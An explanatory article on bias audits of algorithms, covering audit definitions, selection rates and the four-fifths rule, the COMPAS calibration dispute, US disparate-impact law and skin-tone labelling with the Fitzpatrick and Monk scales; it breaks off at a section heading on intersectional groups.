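# Auditing algorithms for racial and gender bias: the test data an audit needs and what audits have changed

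## What a bias audit is

A bias audit is a systematic test of whether an algorithm's results differ between demographic groups, with a report that lets others judge the test. Researchers, journalists, regulators and companies have audited software that screens tenants, ranks job applicants, places advertisements and recognises faces. They do this because an algorithm can perform well on average but badly for a small group.

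Suppose a city agency uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to decide who qualifies for a housing benefit. To test it, caseworkers work out the correct decision for each of 1,000 past applications by hand and compare it with the classifier's. The decisions match in 950 cases, so the classifier is 95% accurate. But it is wrong for 33 of the 100 applicants who belong to a minority group.

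| Applicants | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Majority group | 900 | 17 | 1.9% |
| Minority group | 100 | 33 | 33% |

An official who quotes only the top row says nothing false but omits that the classifier fails one in three minority applicants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same pattern in lending. A credit-scoring model can maximise a lender's profit and still reject creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

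### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, selected using a definition with three requirements. The assessors must be separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. They must compare a particular system with stated expectations, which may be a legal threshold or a looser principle. They must also aim at accountability, meaning that somebody should be able to use the results in a decision about the system. Training a toy model to illustrate a point about fairness does not count as an audit under this definition. The caseworkers' test would count if they work apart from the engineers and the agency means to act on what they find.

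An ordinary accuracy evaluation is mostly for developers, who want a single score to check whether the new version beats the old one. A bias auditor also compares the system's answers with the correct ones, but reports a separate figure for each group, called a disaggregated result. The extra calculation takes minutes. Most of the work is finding out which group each person belongs to and getting enough people from every group.

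A bias audit also differs from a review of an organisation's procedures, in which the reviewer reads policies and records to learn who approved the system and who handles complaints, and may never run the system. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a guide to the field's vocabulary, lists bias audits separately from regulatory inspections, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* describes the bias audit as "targeted, non-comprehensive". Because it is narrow, a bias audit can find equal error rates at an agency that ignores every complaint, while a review of procedures can miss a biased classifier if the agency's paperwork is in order. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued that auditors should look at organisational processes as well as the technical system.

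A bad audit result is not a legal finding of discrimination. Under the US employment law doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, a claimant must prove more than the disproportion. In a June 2026 opinion interpreting the doctrine narrowly, the Justice Department said that claimants must show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcome. They must also name an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce less inequality.

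Group statistics have served better as a reason to investigate than as proof of discrimination. For six decades the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, used data on the race and sex of employers' workforces. Investigators often looked at these data first, though the data were usually not enough to prove discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission voted on December 8, 2026 to stop collecting them. A day later, SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the EEOC had also approved the repeal of its guidelines on assessing adverse impact, the legal term for a gap between groups' selection rates that is large and reliable enough to call for justification. Employers can still face disparate-impact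 claims without those guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had pointed out in July.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The developer's own staff have the best access to a system, because they can get the code, the training data and the logs of past decisions themselves or from a colleague. They also have a reason to go easy on the product, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the public does not regard their audits as independent. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, add that company auditors sometimes drift towards problems that are easy for them to measure and fix, which may not be the ones that worry the people the system affects.

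A paid auditor's access depends on the contract. It can be nearly complete, but the client usually chooses and pays the auditor, and may control what is published. Raji and colleagues cite an audit by the consultancy ORCAA for HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as evidence that a company with some control over publication can manipulate even a hired consultant's work.

Outsiders such as university researchers, journalists and campaign groups also audit systems without permission. They pick their own targets. They generally have the same access as any customer, so they do black-box audits, sending inputs to the system and recording what comes back. Birhane and colleagues found that such auditors struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company once they publish. By contrast, when Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection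 and health care, all of them had some way of giving auditors access to confidential material.

Outside auditors lose less than one might think by not seeing the code. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) point out that nobody can tell what a large system will do just by reading its code, since its behaviour depends on the data that go in. Their example is Reddit, which published part of its ranking algorithm, and expert programmers then disagreed in public about what that part did. Outsiders probably lose more by not having the records of real decisions and any later evidence of which decisions were right.

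The names for these positions are inconsistent. A paid auditor is "second-party" in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), "internal" for Birhane and colleagues, and "external" in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Researchers also disagree about whether outsiders' work counts as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term for auditors with formal access, while Birhane and colleagues include outsiders' work if it meets their definition. Their usage is more practical because much of the best-known evidence of algorithmic bias came from people no company had invited. Anyone reading an audit can ignore the label and find out who chose the auditor, who paid, and who decided what to publish.

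### From housing tests to software

Social scientists were auditing for discrimination long before anyone audited software. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required facts. Sandvig and colleagues date the audit study later, to work on housing by government economists in the 1970s.

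In a housing test, two people of different races, matched as closely as possible in age, appearance and other traits, ask about the same home. If agents treat testers of one race worse over many visits, race is the likely explanation. The method's weakness is that the two testers always differ in ways other than race, and may influence what happens if they know the purpose of the study. Researchers therefore moved towards written applications, where they control every word. In one well-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the signs of the applicant's race. Employers called the Black applicants back markedly less often.

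Two practices carried over to software: testing without the subject's knowledge or consent, and the paired test, in which the auditor submits two inputs that are alike except for a sign of race or gender and compares the results. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues returned the method to housing, where it began, using "sock puppets", false online profiles that each carry the marks of a particular demographic group.

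The early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. But an algorithm audit usually concerns one company's product, so Sandvig and colleagues expected the companies to fight back.

Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including studies that compare accuracy between groups without manipulating anything. The housing-benefit example is one of these. It shows that the classifier is less accurate for minority applicants, but not why. A well-made paired test can show that the sign of race itself changed the answer, but it doesn't measure how often the answers are right.

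### The basic measures

The test set is the collection of people, images, texts or records on which the auditor runs the algorithm. In this example, it is the 1,000 applications. A benchmark is a published test set that many researchers share. If the test set contains too few people from a group, or none, the auditor cannot detect bias against that group, however severe.

An error can be a false positive, which is a "yes" where the right answer was "no", or a false negative, which is the reverse. Suppose that 60% of applicants in each group really qualify for the benefit, and that the 50 errors are divided as follows.

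| | Minority group (100) | Majority group (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who qualify | 60 | 540 |
| Qualified but refused (false negatives) | 28 | 8 |
| Unqualified but approved (false positives) | 5 | 9 |
| Approved in all | 37 | 541 |
| Selection rate | 37% | 60% |

The classifier rejects 47% of qualified minority applicants, compared with 1.5% of qualified majority applicants. These false negatives are the errors that hurt people applying for a benefit, whereas a fraud detector hurts people through false positives, which wrongly accuse them.

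The bottom row gives the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision, whether or not that decision is correct. Dividing the minority's rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio, which is 0.62 here. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists this rule among the guides of established auditing, along with the impact ratios that New York City's audit law requires for hiring tools. Selection rates are appealing partly because an auditor can compute them without knowing which decisions were correct.

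The drawback is that two groups' selection rates can match even when many decisions are wrong. If the 33 minority errors had been 16 false negatives and 17 false positives, the minority's selection rate would have been 61%, equal to the majority's, but one decision in three would still have been wrong. A selection rate for a whole process can also hide gaps at particular stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. At the shortlisting stage, however, the impact ratios were 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones, both far too low to be explained by chance.

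A group's average error rate can also hide differences within the group. If half of the 100 minority applicants are women and 27 of the 33 errors affect them, the error rate is 54% for minority women and 12% for minority men. Minority women are an intersectional group, meaning a group defined by two or more characteristics together. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* argued for reporting results for such groups separately in face analysis. But each split leaves fewer people in each group, and Ferrara warns that many apparent violations in small intersectional groups are noise.

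Overall accuracy also depends on the make-up of the test set. A representative test set has people and conditions that match those in actual use. If a tenth of the city's real applicants belong to the minority, the caseworkers' 1,000 applications are representative in that respect. A balanced test set has similar numbers from every group, whatever their shares of the population. With 500 applicants from each group and the same error rates as before, the classifier would make about 174 mistakes, and its overall accuracy would drop from 95% to 83%. The agency can use a representative set to estimate how many mistakes to expect next year, but a balanced set gives a far more precise measure of the minority's error rate because it includes 500 minority applicants instead of 100.

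### The steps of an audit

The design of an audit influences its result, so *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) urges evaluators to document their choices and the reasons for them. The stakes go beyond a wasted study: *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a faulty system. The work runs roughly in this order:

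1. Choose the measure. Decide which decision to examine, which error or rate to compare, and how large a gap would count as a problem.
2. Choose the groups, including intersectional ones, and settle how to establish who belongs to each.
3. Build or find a test set that includes every group, with right answers if the measure needs them.
4. Check its size and composition. Each group needs enough members to reveal a gap of the size that matters, and the material should resemble what the system meets in use.
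5. Run the test on the system as people actually use it, and record the version, the settings and the date.
6. Report the disaggregated results along with the method, send them to the people who can change the system, and test again once they have changed it.

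## Choosing what to measure

An auditor who measures the wrong thing can miss a serious bias. In the housing-benefit example, an auditor who compared only selection rates could have found them equal and missed that the classifier got one in three decisions about minority applicants wrong.

It makes sense, then, to start with the decision being tested and the harm it can do. A hiring tool can keep an applicant from getting a job. Employers know whom they advanced but seldom know which rejected applicants would have done the work well, so auditors of hiring tools usually compare groups' selection rates. Police who rely on face recognition can arrest the wrong person after a false match, in which the software treats two different people as the same person, so the auditor needs each group's false match rate. If a hospital uses a program to choose patients for extra care, the program harms the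 sick patients it passes over, so the false negative rate is the natural choice.

Many tools only produce a score, and someone else decides what score is good enough. For such tools, New York City's audit law has the auditor compute the share of each group that scores above the median, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe in *Auditing the Audits*. They object that the measures in the city's audits do not match how employers use the tools. For example, if 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio (here, the women's rate divided by the men's) is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the ratio is 0.43. The auditor therefore has to ask the employer what cut-off it uses.

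### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Call the group of interest group 1 and the most selected group group 2. If n₁ people in group 1 apply and the tool selects k₁ of them, then:

selection rate: s₁ = k₁ / n₁

impact ratio: s₁ / s₂

A low ratio can come about by chance, particularly when few people applied. The usual check is a pooled two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would tend to produce:

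pooled rate: p = (k₁ + k₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

test statistic: z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The pooled rate is the selection rate of both groups combined. The square root is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had that same true rate, and z is the observed gap divided by this typical gap. The auditor ignores the sign of z, which is negative when group 1 does worse. If the groups' true rates were equal, a value of 1.96 or more would occur about one time in twenty.

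*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) recorded adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 4.95 |

The ratio falls below four-fifths in both rows. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time, so the auditor cannot rule out chance. With 1,000 of each, chance would produce it less than once in a million times.

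The ratio can also miss a real disparity in large groups. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule. Yet the gap is about 11 standard errors, and 800 fewer women are selected than would be at the men's rate. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds for missing such disparities.

The auditor must also decide in advance which decisions to pool. Bommasani and colleagues studied applicants whom the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but about a tenth of the individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

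### Why the rule is only a rule of thumb

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the version in force in 2024 (EEOC, 2024), a gap smaller than the rule's threshold could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if the numbers were small and the difference was not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive had brought in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates. Where the numbers were too small to be reliable, officials could look at results over a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere.

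Gerchick and colleagues quote the EEOC's description of the four-fifths rule as "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.8 has no special significance, and the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that passes 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.92. The same tool rejects 2% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, a rate five times as high. When the unfavourable outcome is rare and serious, an auditor should also report how often it happens to each group.

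The guidelines also had a "bottom line" provision. Officials looked first at the whole selection process, and if that showed no adverse impact, they normally left the separate stages alone. At Barcelona Activa, women did about as well as men overall but worse at the shortlist, so an auditor who worked this way would have missed that difference.

An impact ratio is evidence for only the first of three steps in a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps. First, the claimant must tie the disparity to a particular practice. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant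 must show that the employer refuses to adopt a less unequal alternative.

Even in employment law, figures showing a racial disparity may not be enough to prove discrimination. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the workers relied on figures showing that most cannery jobs went to nonwhite workers and most of the other jobs to white ones. The Supreme Court held that such figures could not establish a case by themselves, because the workers had to identify the practice that produced the difference. An employer who reacts to such figures too quickly also risks breaking the law. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the department had no strong evidence that it would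 have lost a disparate-impact case.

The Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they allowed liability for unequal effects alone and so pushed employers towards race-based decisions. It also argued that an employer can easily pass the second step, by showing only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. This is the executive branch's reading of the statute. The opinion does not amend Title VII, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) noted.

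The EEOC voted two to one in December to repeal the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Before the vote, the commission had written that repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, National Law Review reported. Auditors can still compute impact ratios, but they can no longer cite the EEOC as the authority for the 0.8 threshold.

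### Equal error rates and calibration

Two other standards compare a tool's output with what turned out to be true. The first, equal error rates, requires a tool to have the same false positive rate in every group and the same false negative rate in every group. The false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that the tool marks "yes", and the false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that it marks "no". Researchers call equal error rates "equalized odds" and equal selection rates "statistical parity".

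The second standard is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. If 60% of white defendants who score 7 reoffend, 60% of Black defendants who score 7 should too. For a tool that only flags people or doesn't, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that the flag is correct for the same share of flagged people in each group.

A 2016 dispute over criminal risk scores showed that a tool can come close to meeting one of these standards while badly failing the other, though both sound like minimum requirements. COMPAS, a program made by the company then called Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. American judges have consulted such scores in bail and sentencing decisions. For *Machine Bias*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida,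 and checked public records to see who faced new criminal charges within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| ProPublica's figures | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

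ProPublica stressed the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a lower-risk rating. Northpointe's researchers replied that the third row was the proper test. They argued that defendants with a higher-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and that ProPublica's comparison did not account for the higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants in the data.

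ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed little about the numbers. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended and checked how COMPAS had rated them. Northpointe grouped them by rating and checked how many later reoffended. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about ProPublica's measure, as does a judge who reads the score as a probability about Northpointe's.

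### Why the two standards conflict

Researchers soon proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. The obstacle is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the right answer is "yes". Jon Kleinberg, Manish Raghavan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that a calibrated score can give the same average score to both groups' reoffenders, and the same average to both groups' non-reoffenders, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova gave a short proof of a similar result for flags.

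Let p be a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate. Out of N people, pN will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor still differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must also differ unless the tool makes no false positives.

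The table below shows the results of two imaginary tools used on the same people. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 30 of 100 will.

| | Calibrated tool: A | Calibrated tool: B | Equal-error tool: A | Equal-error tool: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 25 | 50 | 38 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 45 | 15 | 40 | 24 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 30 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
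| Risk if flagged | 60% | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| Risk if not flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

With the calibrated tool, a flag means a 60% risk of reoffending in either group, but the tool wrongly flags 30 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend and only 10 of the 70 in group B. The second tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but a flag means an 80% risk for a member of A and 63% for a member of B, so a judge who treats all flagged people alike is too harsh on B or too lenient on A.

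In ProPublica's data, the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, the formula gives a Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one, even if precision and false negative rates had been identical. The actual ratio was 1.9. A court could equalize the false positive rates of a calibrated score by using a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

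ProPublica's measure fits the decision better because the harm at stake is jail for someone who would not have reoffended. But a gap in false positive rates does not prove that a tool treats similar people differently, because unequal base rates alone can produce one. An auditor who reports the gap should therefore report the base rates beside it. The two standards conflict less as base rates converge, and a tool can come close to meeting both when the rates are nearly equal.

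### What each measure needs

Auditors need a reliable record of the correct answers to measure error rates or calibration. They usually have one for face recognition, because they can use photographs of people whose identities are already known. They also have one for a diagnostic algorithm if every patient later gets a definitive diagnosis, whatever the algorithm recommended.

Criminal records are less reliable because ProPublica could use them to count only new charges, not all new crimes. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the recorded reoffending rate is too high for Black defendants, and some of the high-risk flags counted as correct reflect differences in policing rather than behavior. Better statistical methods can't correct this because the calibration figures and the error rates come from the same records.

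Lending and hiring records have a different gap. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer never sees the work of the people it turned down. Error rates computed only on successful applicants therefore leave out false negatives, the errors that hurt people most.

Sometimes the record is complete but describes the wrong thing. One American health-care algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs as a substitute for how ill they were. The pymetrics models raise a similar problem. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the company trains each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database by how they play online games. An auditor who treated those training labels as correct answers would measure how well the model recognises people who play like the current staff, which could be a poor guide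 to who would do the job well. If the employer's past hiring was biased, the labels would be biased too.

Selection rates avoid all of these difficulties because they can be calculated without a record of right answers. But they don't show whether a difference between groups has a legitimate explanation. If a job requires an engineering degree and a smaller share of female than male applicants have one, an unbiased tool will select women at a lower rate.

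Ferrara's thesis includes a method for this problem, CONDOR, which works on rankings even when the auditor cannot see how the system calculates them. It removes the part of both rank and group membership that job-related features can explain, then tests whether any association between the two remains. The auditor still has to decide which features count as job-related. An auditor who accepts a bad criterion, such as a degree the job does not need, will explain away a disparity that the audit should report. It is safer to publish the raw selection rates next to the adjusted result.

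### Equal rates from a bad predictor

Critics of these measures point out that a useless tool can pass. A coin toss that approves half of all applicants selects every group at the same rate, with false positive and false negative rates of 50% in each. A tool that gives everyone in group A from the table above a risk of 50% and everyone in group B a risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish between people in the same group. A court that detained everyone with a score above 40% would detain everyone in group A.

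An organisation can also close a gap by treating the better-served group worse. The agency with the housing-benefit classifier could raise the majority's false negative rate to the minority's 47% by refusing another 244 qualified people from the majority, without helping any minority applicant.

A bias audit compares groups, and nobody should use it as the only test of whether a tool is any good. In both of these cases, the defect is obvious if the auditor publishes each group's rates as well as the gap or ratio between them. A reader who sees "47% and 47%" knows that the classifier fails nearly half of the qualified applicants, and a comparison with the previous version shows that it used to fail far fewer. The objection still applies to a certificate that gives only an impact ratio of 1.

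Published selection rates can also miss bias. Ferrara describes models that favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates match. To detect this, the thesis proposes breaking each decision down into the contribution of each feature, then training a second classifier to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If it predicts better than chance, the features are contributing differently to decisions about different groups. An outsider who sees only final decisions may not be able to run this test. The test could also come out positive because the groups differ in a real qualification, so a positive result is a reason to examine the features one by one.

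Because many measures are defensible, an auditor or client who has already seen the results can usually find one that makes the system look good. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for a related trick, in which auditors pick the data or models that produce the most favourable figures. The simplest precaution is to write down, before anyone runs the system, the decision, the measure, the cut-off and the size of gap that would count as a problem, and to publish that note with the results.

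## Deciding which groups to compare and who belongs to them

After choosing a measure, an auditor needs a group label for everyone in the test set. This requires choosing the categories and then assigning each person to one by asking them, having a stranger judge their photograph, or using a statistical formula. Wrong labels can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one.

### Race, ethnicity or skin tone

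Race is a social category based on ancestry and appearance, and societies draw its boundaries differently. Ethnicity refers to shared origin or culture. American forms have traditionally listed "Hispanic or Latino" as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. Skin tone is a physical trait that varies within every race.

The right groups to compare depend on how the system could come to treat people differently. A hiring tool that reads résumés has no information about an applicant's skin tone, but names, schools and addresses all carry information about race, so race is the natural category. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) argue in *Skin Deep* that image-analysis software works only with visible features, and that people of the same race can look very different from each other. For such software, skin tone is closer than race to what might cause the errors.

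Skin tone is not always enough for an audit of face recognition. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies. In one, Black people had a higher false match rate than white people, but their skin tone in the photographs did not explain it. In the other, the software more often failed to match Black people with their own photographs, and the better explanation was that some cameras took poor pictures of darker skin. An auditor with only skin-tone labels might miss the first problem, while one with only race labels would not learn that a better camera might fix the second. Recording both is worthwhile where possible.

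Audits need to record skin tone and race separately. Barrett and her co-authors reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone and found four that used racial terms as skin-tone categories. One sorted skin into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin. It had four types, defined by how easily the skin burns and tans. In 1988 he added two more for darker skin. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI skin never burns. Doctors determine a patient's type by questioning or examining them.

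Computer-vision researchers adopted the six types but usually assigned them by looking at photographs, as Joy Buolamwini did for the test set in *Gender Shades*. Howard and colleagues object that a type assigned this way is not a Fitzpatrick type, because nobody has asked the person about sunburn. They also tested the scale as its inventor intended, by asking 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 white, how their skin reacted to the sun. They measured the lightness of the volunteers' skin with a colormeter, a calibrated instrument held against the cheek. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in lightness, while whether a volunteer was Black or white accounted for 72%.

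Howard and colleagues advise against using the scale to evaluate computer vision at all. Their sample probably makes race look like a better predictor than it is, since the two groups' skin readings barely overlapped. Race would have predicted less well in a sample with many South Asian or Latin American volunteers. But the main objection, that a question about sunburn is a poor way to learn someone's skin colour, still stands.

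The Monk scale, which the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten skin tones. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), a Google study that Monk co-wrote, describes how annotators apply it. They see the whole photograph with a box around one person, pick the reference colour closest to that person's skin, and note which part of the body they relied on. Finer scales exist, including a 36-tone chart, but so many shades make the task harder and may reduce agreement between annotators.

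### How often annotators disagree

Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, had annotators apply the Monk scale to photographs of 1,000 people, 100 for each tone. The annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step of each other 88% of the time. Two people picking tones at random would do so 10% and 28% of the time. The labels are therefore quite informative, but an auditor should not rely on the exact tone chosen.

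When labellers disagree by one step about someone's skin tone, the disagreement matters most at the boundary between groups. If an auditor calls tones 1 to 5 "lighter" and 6 to 10 "darker", many people near the middle could end up in either group, depending on who labelled them. To check whether the choice of boundary is creating the gap between groups, the auditor can move the boundary one step each way and see whether the gap remains.

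Annotators' backgrounds also affect how they rate skin tone. Schumann and colleagues photographed 19 people under varied conditions and collected 25 ratings for each picture, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. For 18 of the 19 people, the median rating was within one step of Monk's own, but ratings differed measurably by country. In a smaller trial with professional photographers, those in India rated some subjects between 3 and 5, while those in the United States rated the same subjects between 5 and 7. Profession also affected how annotators approached the task. In a pilot, dermatologists tried to judge the skin under people's clothes.

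Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per photograph instead of the usual three, with two from annotators in each of five regions. For well-lit photographs, one from each region is probably enough. They suggest considering annotators from the region where the system will operate, if the auditor knows it.

Annotators can agree on a skin tone and still be wrong. In an experiment with 165 annotators, Barrett and colleagues found more agreement on photographs that showed a face than on pictures of skin alone. A face gives annotators more information, but it can also lead them to guess the person's race and adjust the rating to fit. Readers of published work often cannot check for this, because only nine of the 50 papers in the review included their method for labelling skin, an analysis of disagreement and the number of people with each tone.

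### What lighting does to a rating

Under intense light, a person with the darkest Monk tone can look like a 3, according to Matias and colleagues. Software that reads skin colour from pixels is especially prone to such errors. Howard and colleagues computed facial lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, from many photographs of each volunteer. Readings for the same person spanned nearly 40 points on average, three times the 13-point difference between the average Black and average white volunteer. Much of the variation came from the cameras. With one camera, controlled conditions and a correction for a plain grey background, the readings had a correlation of 0.92 with the colormeter's, compared with 0.45 without those controls.

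These errors differ across groups. *True to Tone* (2026), a study of virtual humans made from photographs, compared automated skin measurements under three kinds of lighting. Between the best lighting and the worst, the median error for the second-darkest of six skin classes rose from about 4 points to 40, while the error for the two lightest classes hardly changed. Automated labels can therefore be least reliable for the people a skin-tone audit most needs to identify.

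Trained people seem to cope better. In Schumann and colleagues' study, the typical rating was 0.78 of a step from Monk's, whether the picture was well or badly lit. That is encouraging, but the result comes from only 19 people, and their ratings were compared with Monk's judgement of photographs, not with instrument measurements. The scale also has no exact physical standard. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that the scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting.

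Poor skin-tone labels can lead an auditor to attribute bias to the wrong trait. Howard and colleagues showed this by inventing face-matching scores that depended on age, gender and skin lightness, but not on race. They then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to find which traits predicted the scores. With colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. With lightness taken from photographs by various cameras on various days, it selected lightness in 29% of runs and race in almost all, because the race labels predicted true skin lightness better than the photographs did. They suggest deciding beforehand which of the related traits to analyse, or being cautious about whichever one the procedure selects.

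### Labels people choose and labels others assign

Self-reported labels show how a system treats people who identify with a group, while annotators' labels show how it treats people whom others see as members. Schumann and colleagues advise choosing between them according to the question being studied. Self-reported race is usually best for a hiring audit, partly because a tool may react to an applicant's address or school regardless of how the applicant looks. Perceived race fits better in an audit of whether landlords reject people on sight, because those landlords would be reacting to the race they perceive.

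Most audits use two gender labels, which leave out nonbinary people and don't distinguish between the sex on a person's documents, the gender the person identifies with, and the gender a stranger would guess. Using a stranger's guess as the correct answer can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If an annotator and a face classifier both label a trans woman as a man, the audit counts the classifier's mistake as correct, and auditors could discover the error only by asking her.

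Most data also includes few nonbinary people. In the pymetrics hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, 0.07% of applicants gave their gender as "other". That is more than 2,000 of the 3.4 million applicants, but fewer than two for a position with the average number of applications. An auditor could compute a selection rate for all of them together, but not for each position. When there are too few people even for that, it is better to publish the count and say that no result is available than to silently drop these people or reassign them.

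Racial categories are also hard to apply when a system operates in several countries. The pymetrics applicants came from the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Australia, among other places, and "Asian" was the most common race they reported. In an American audit that label identifies a minority, though it groups people of Chinese and Indian descent together. In India it would cover almost every applicant and would not distinguish them by caste or religion, which are more likely grounds for discrimination there. Audits for different countries therefore need different categories, and pooling their results under one set of labels can make the results meaningless. Skin tone can be compared across countries more easily, but the photographers' ratings show that even skin tone labels depend on where the annotators live.

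### Choosing intersectional groups in advance

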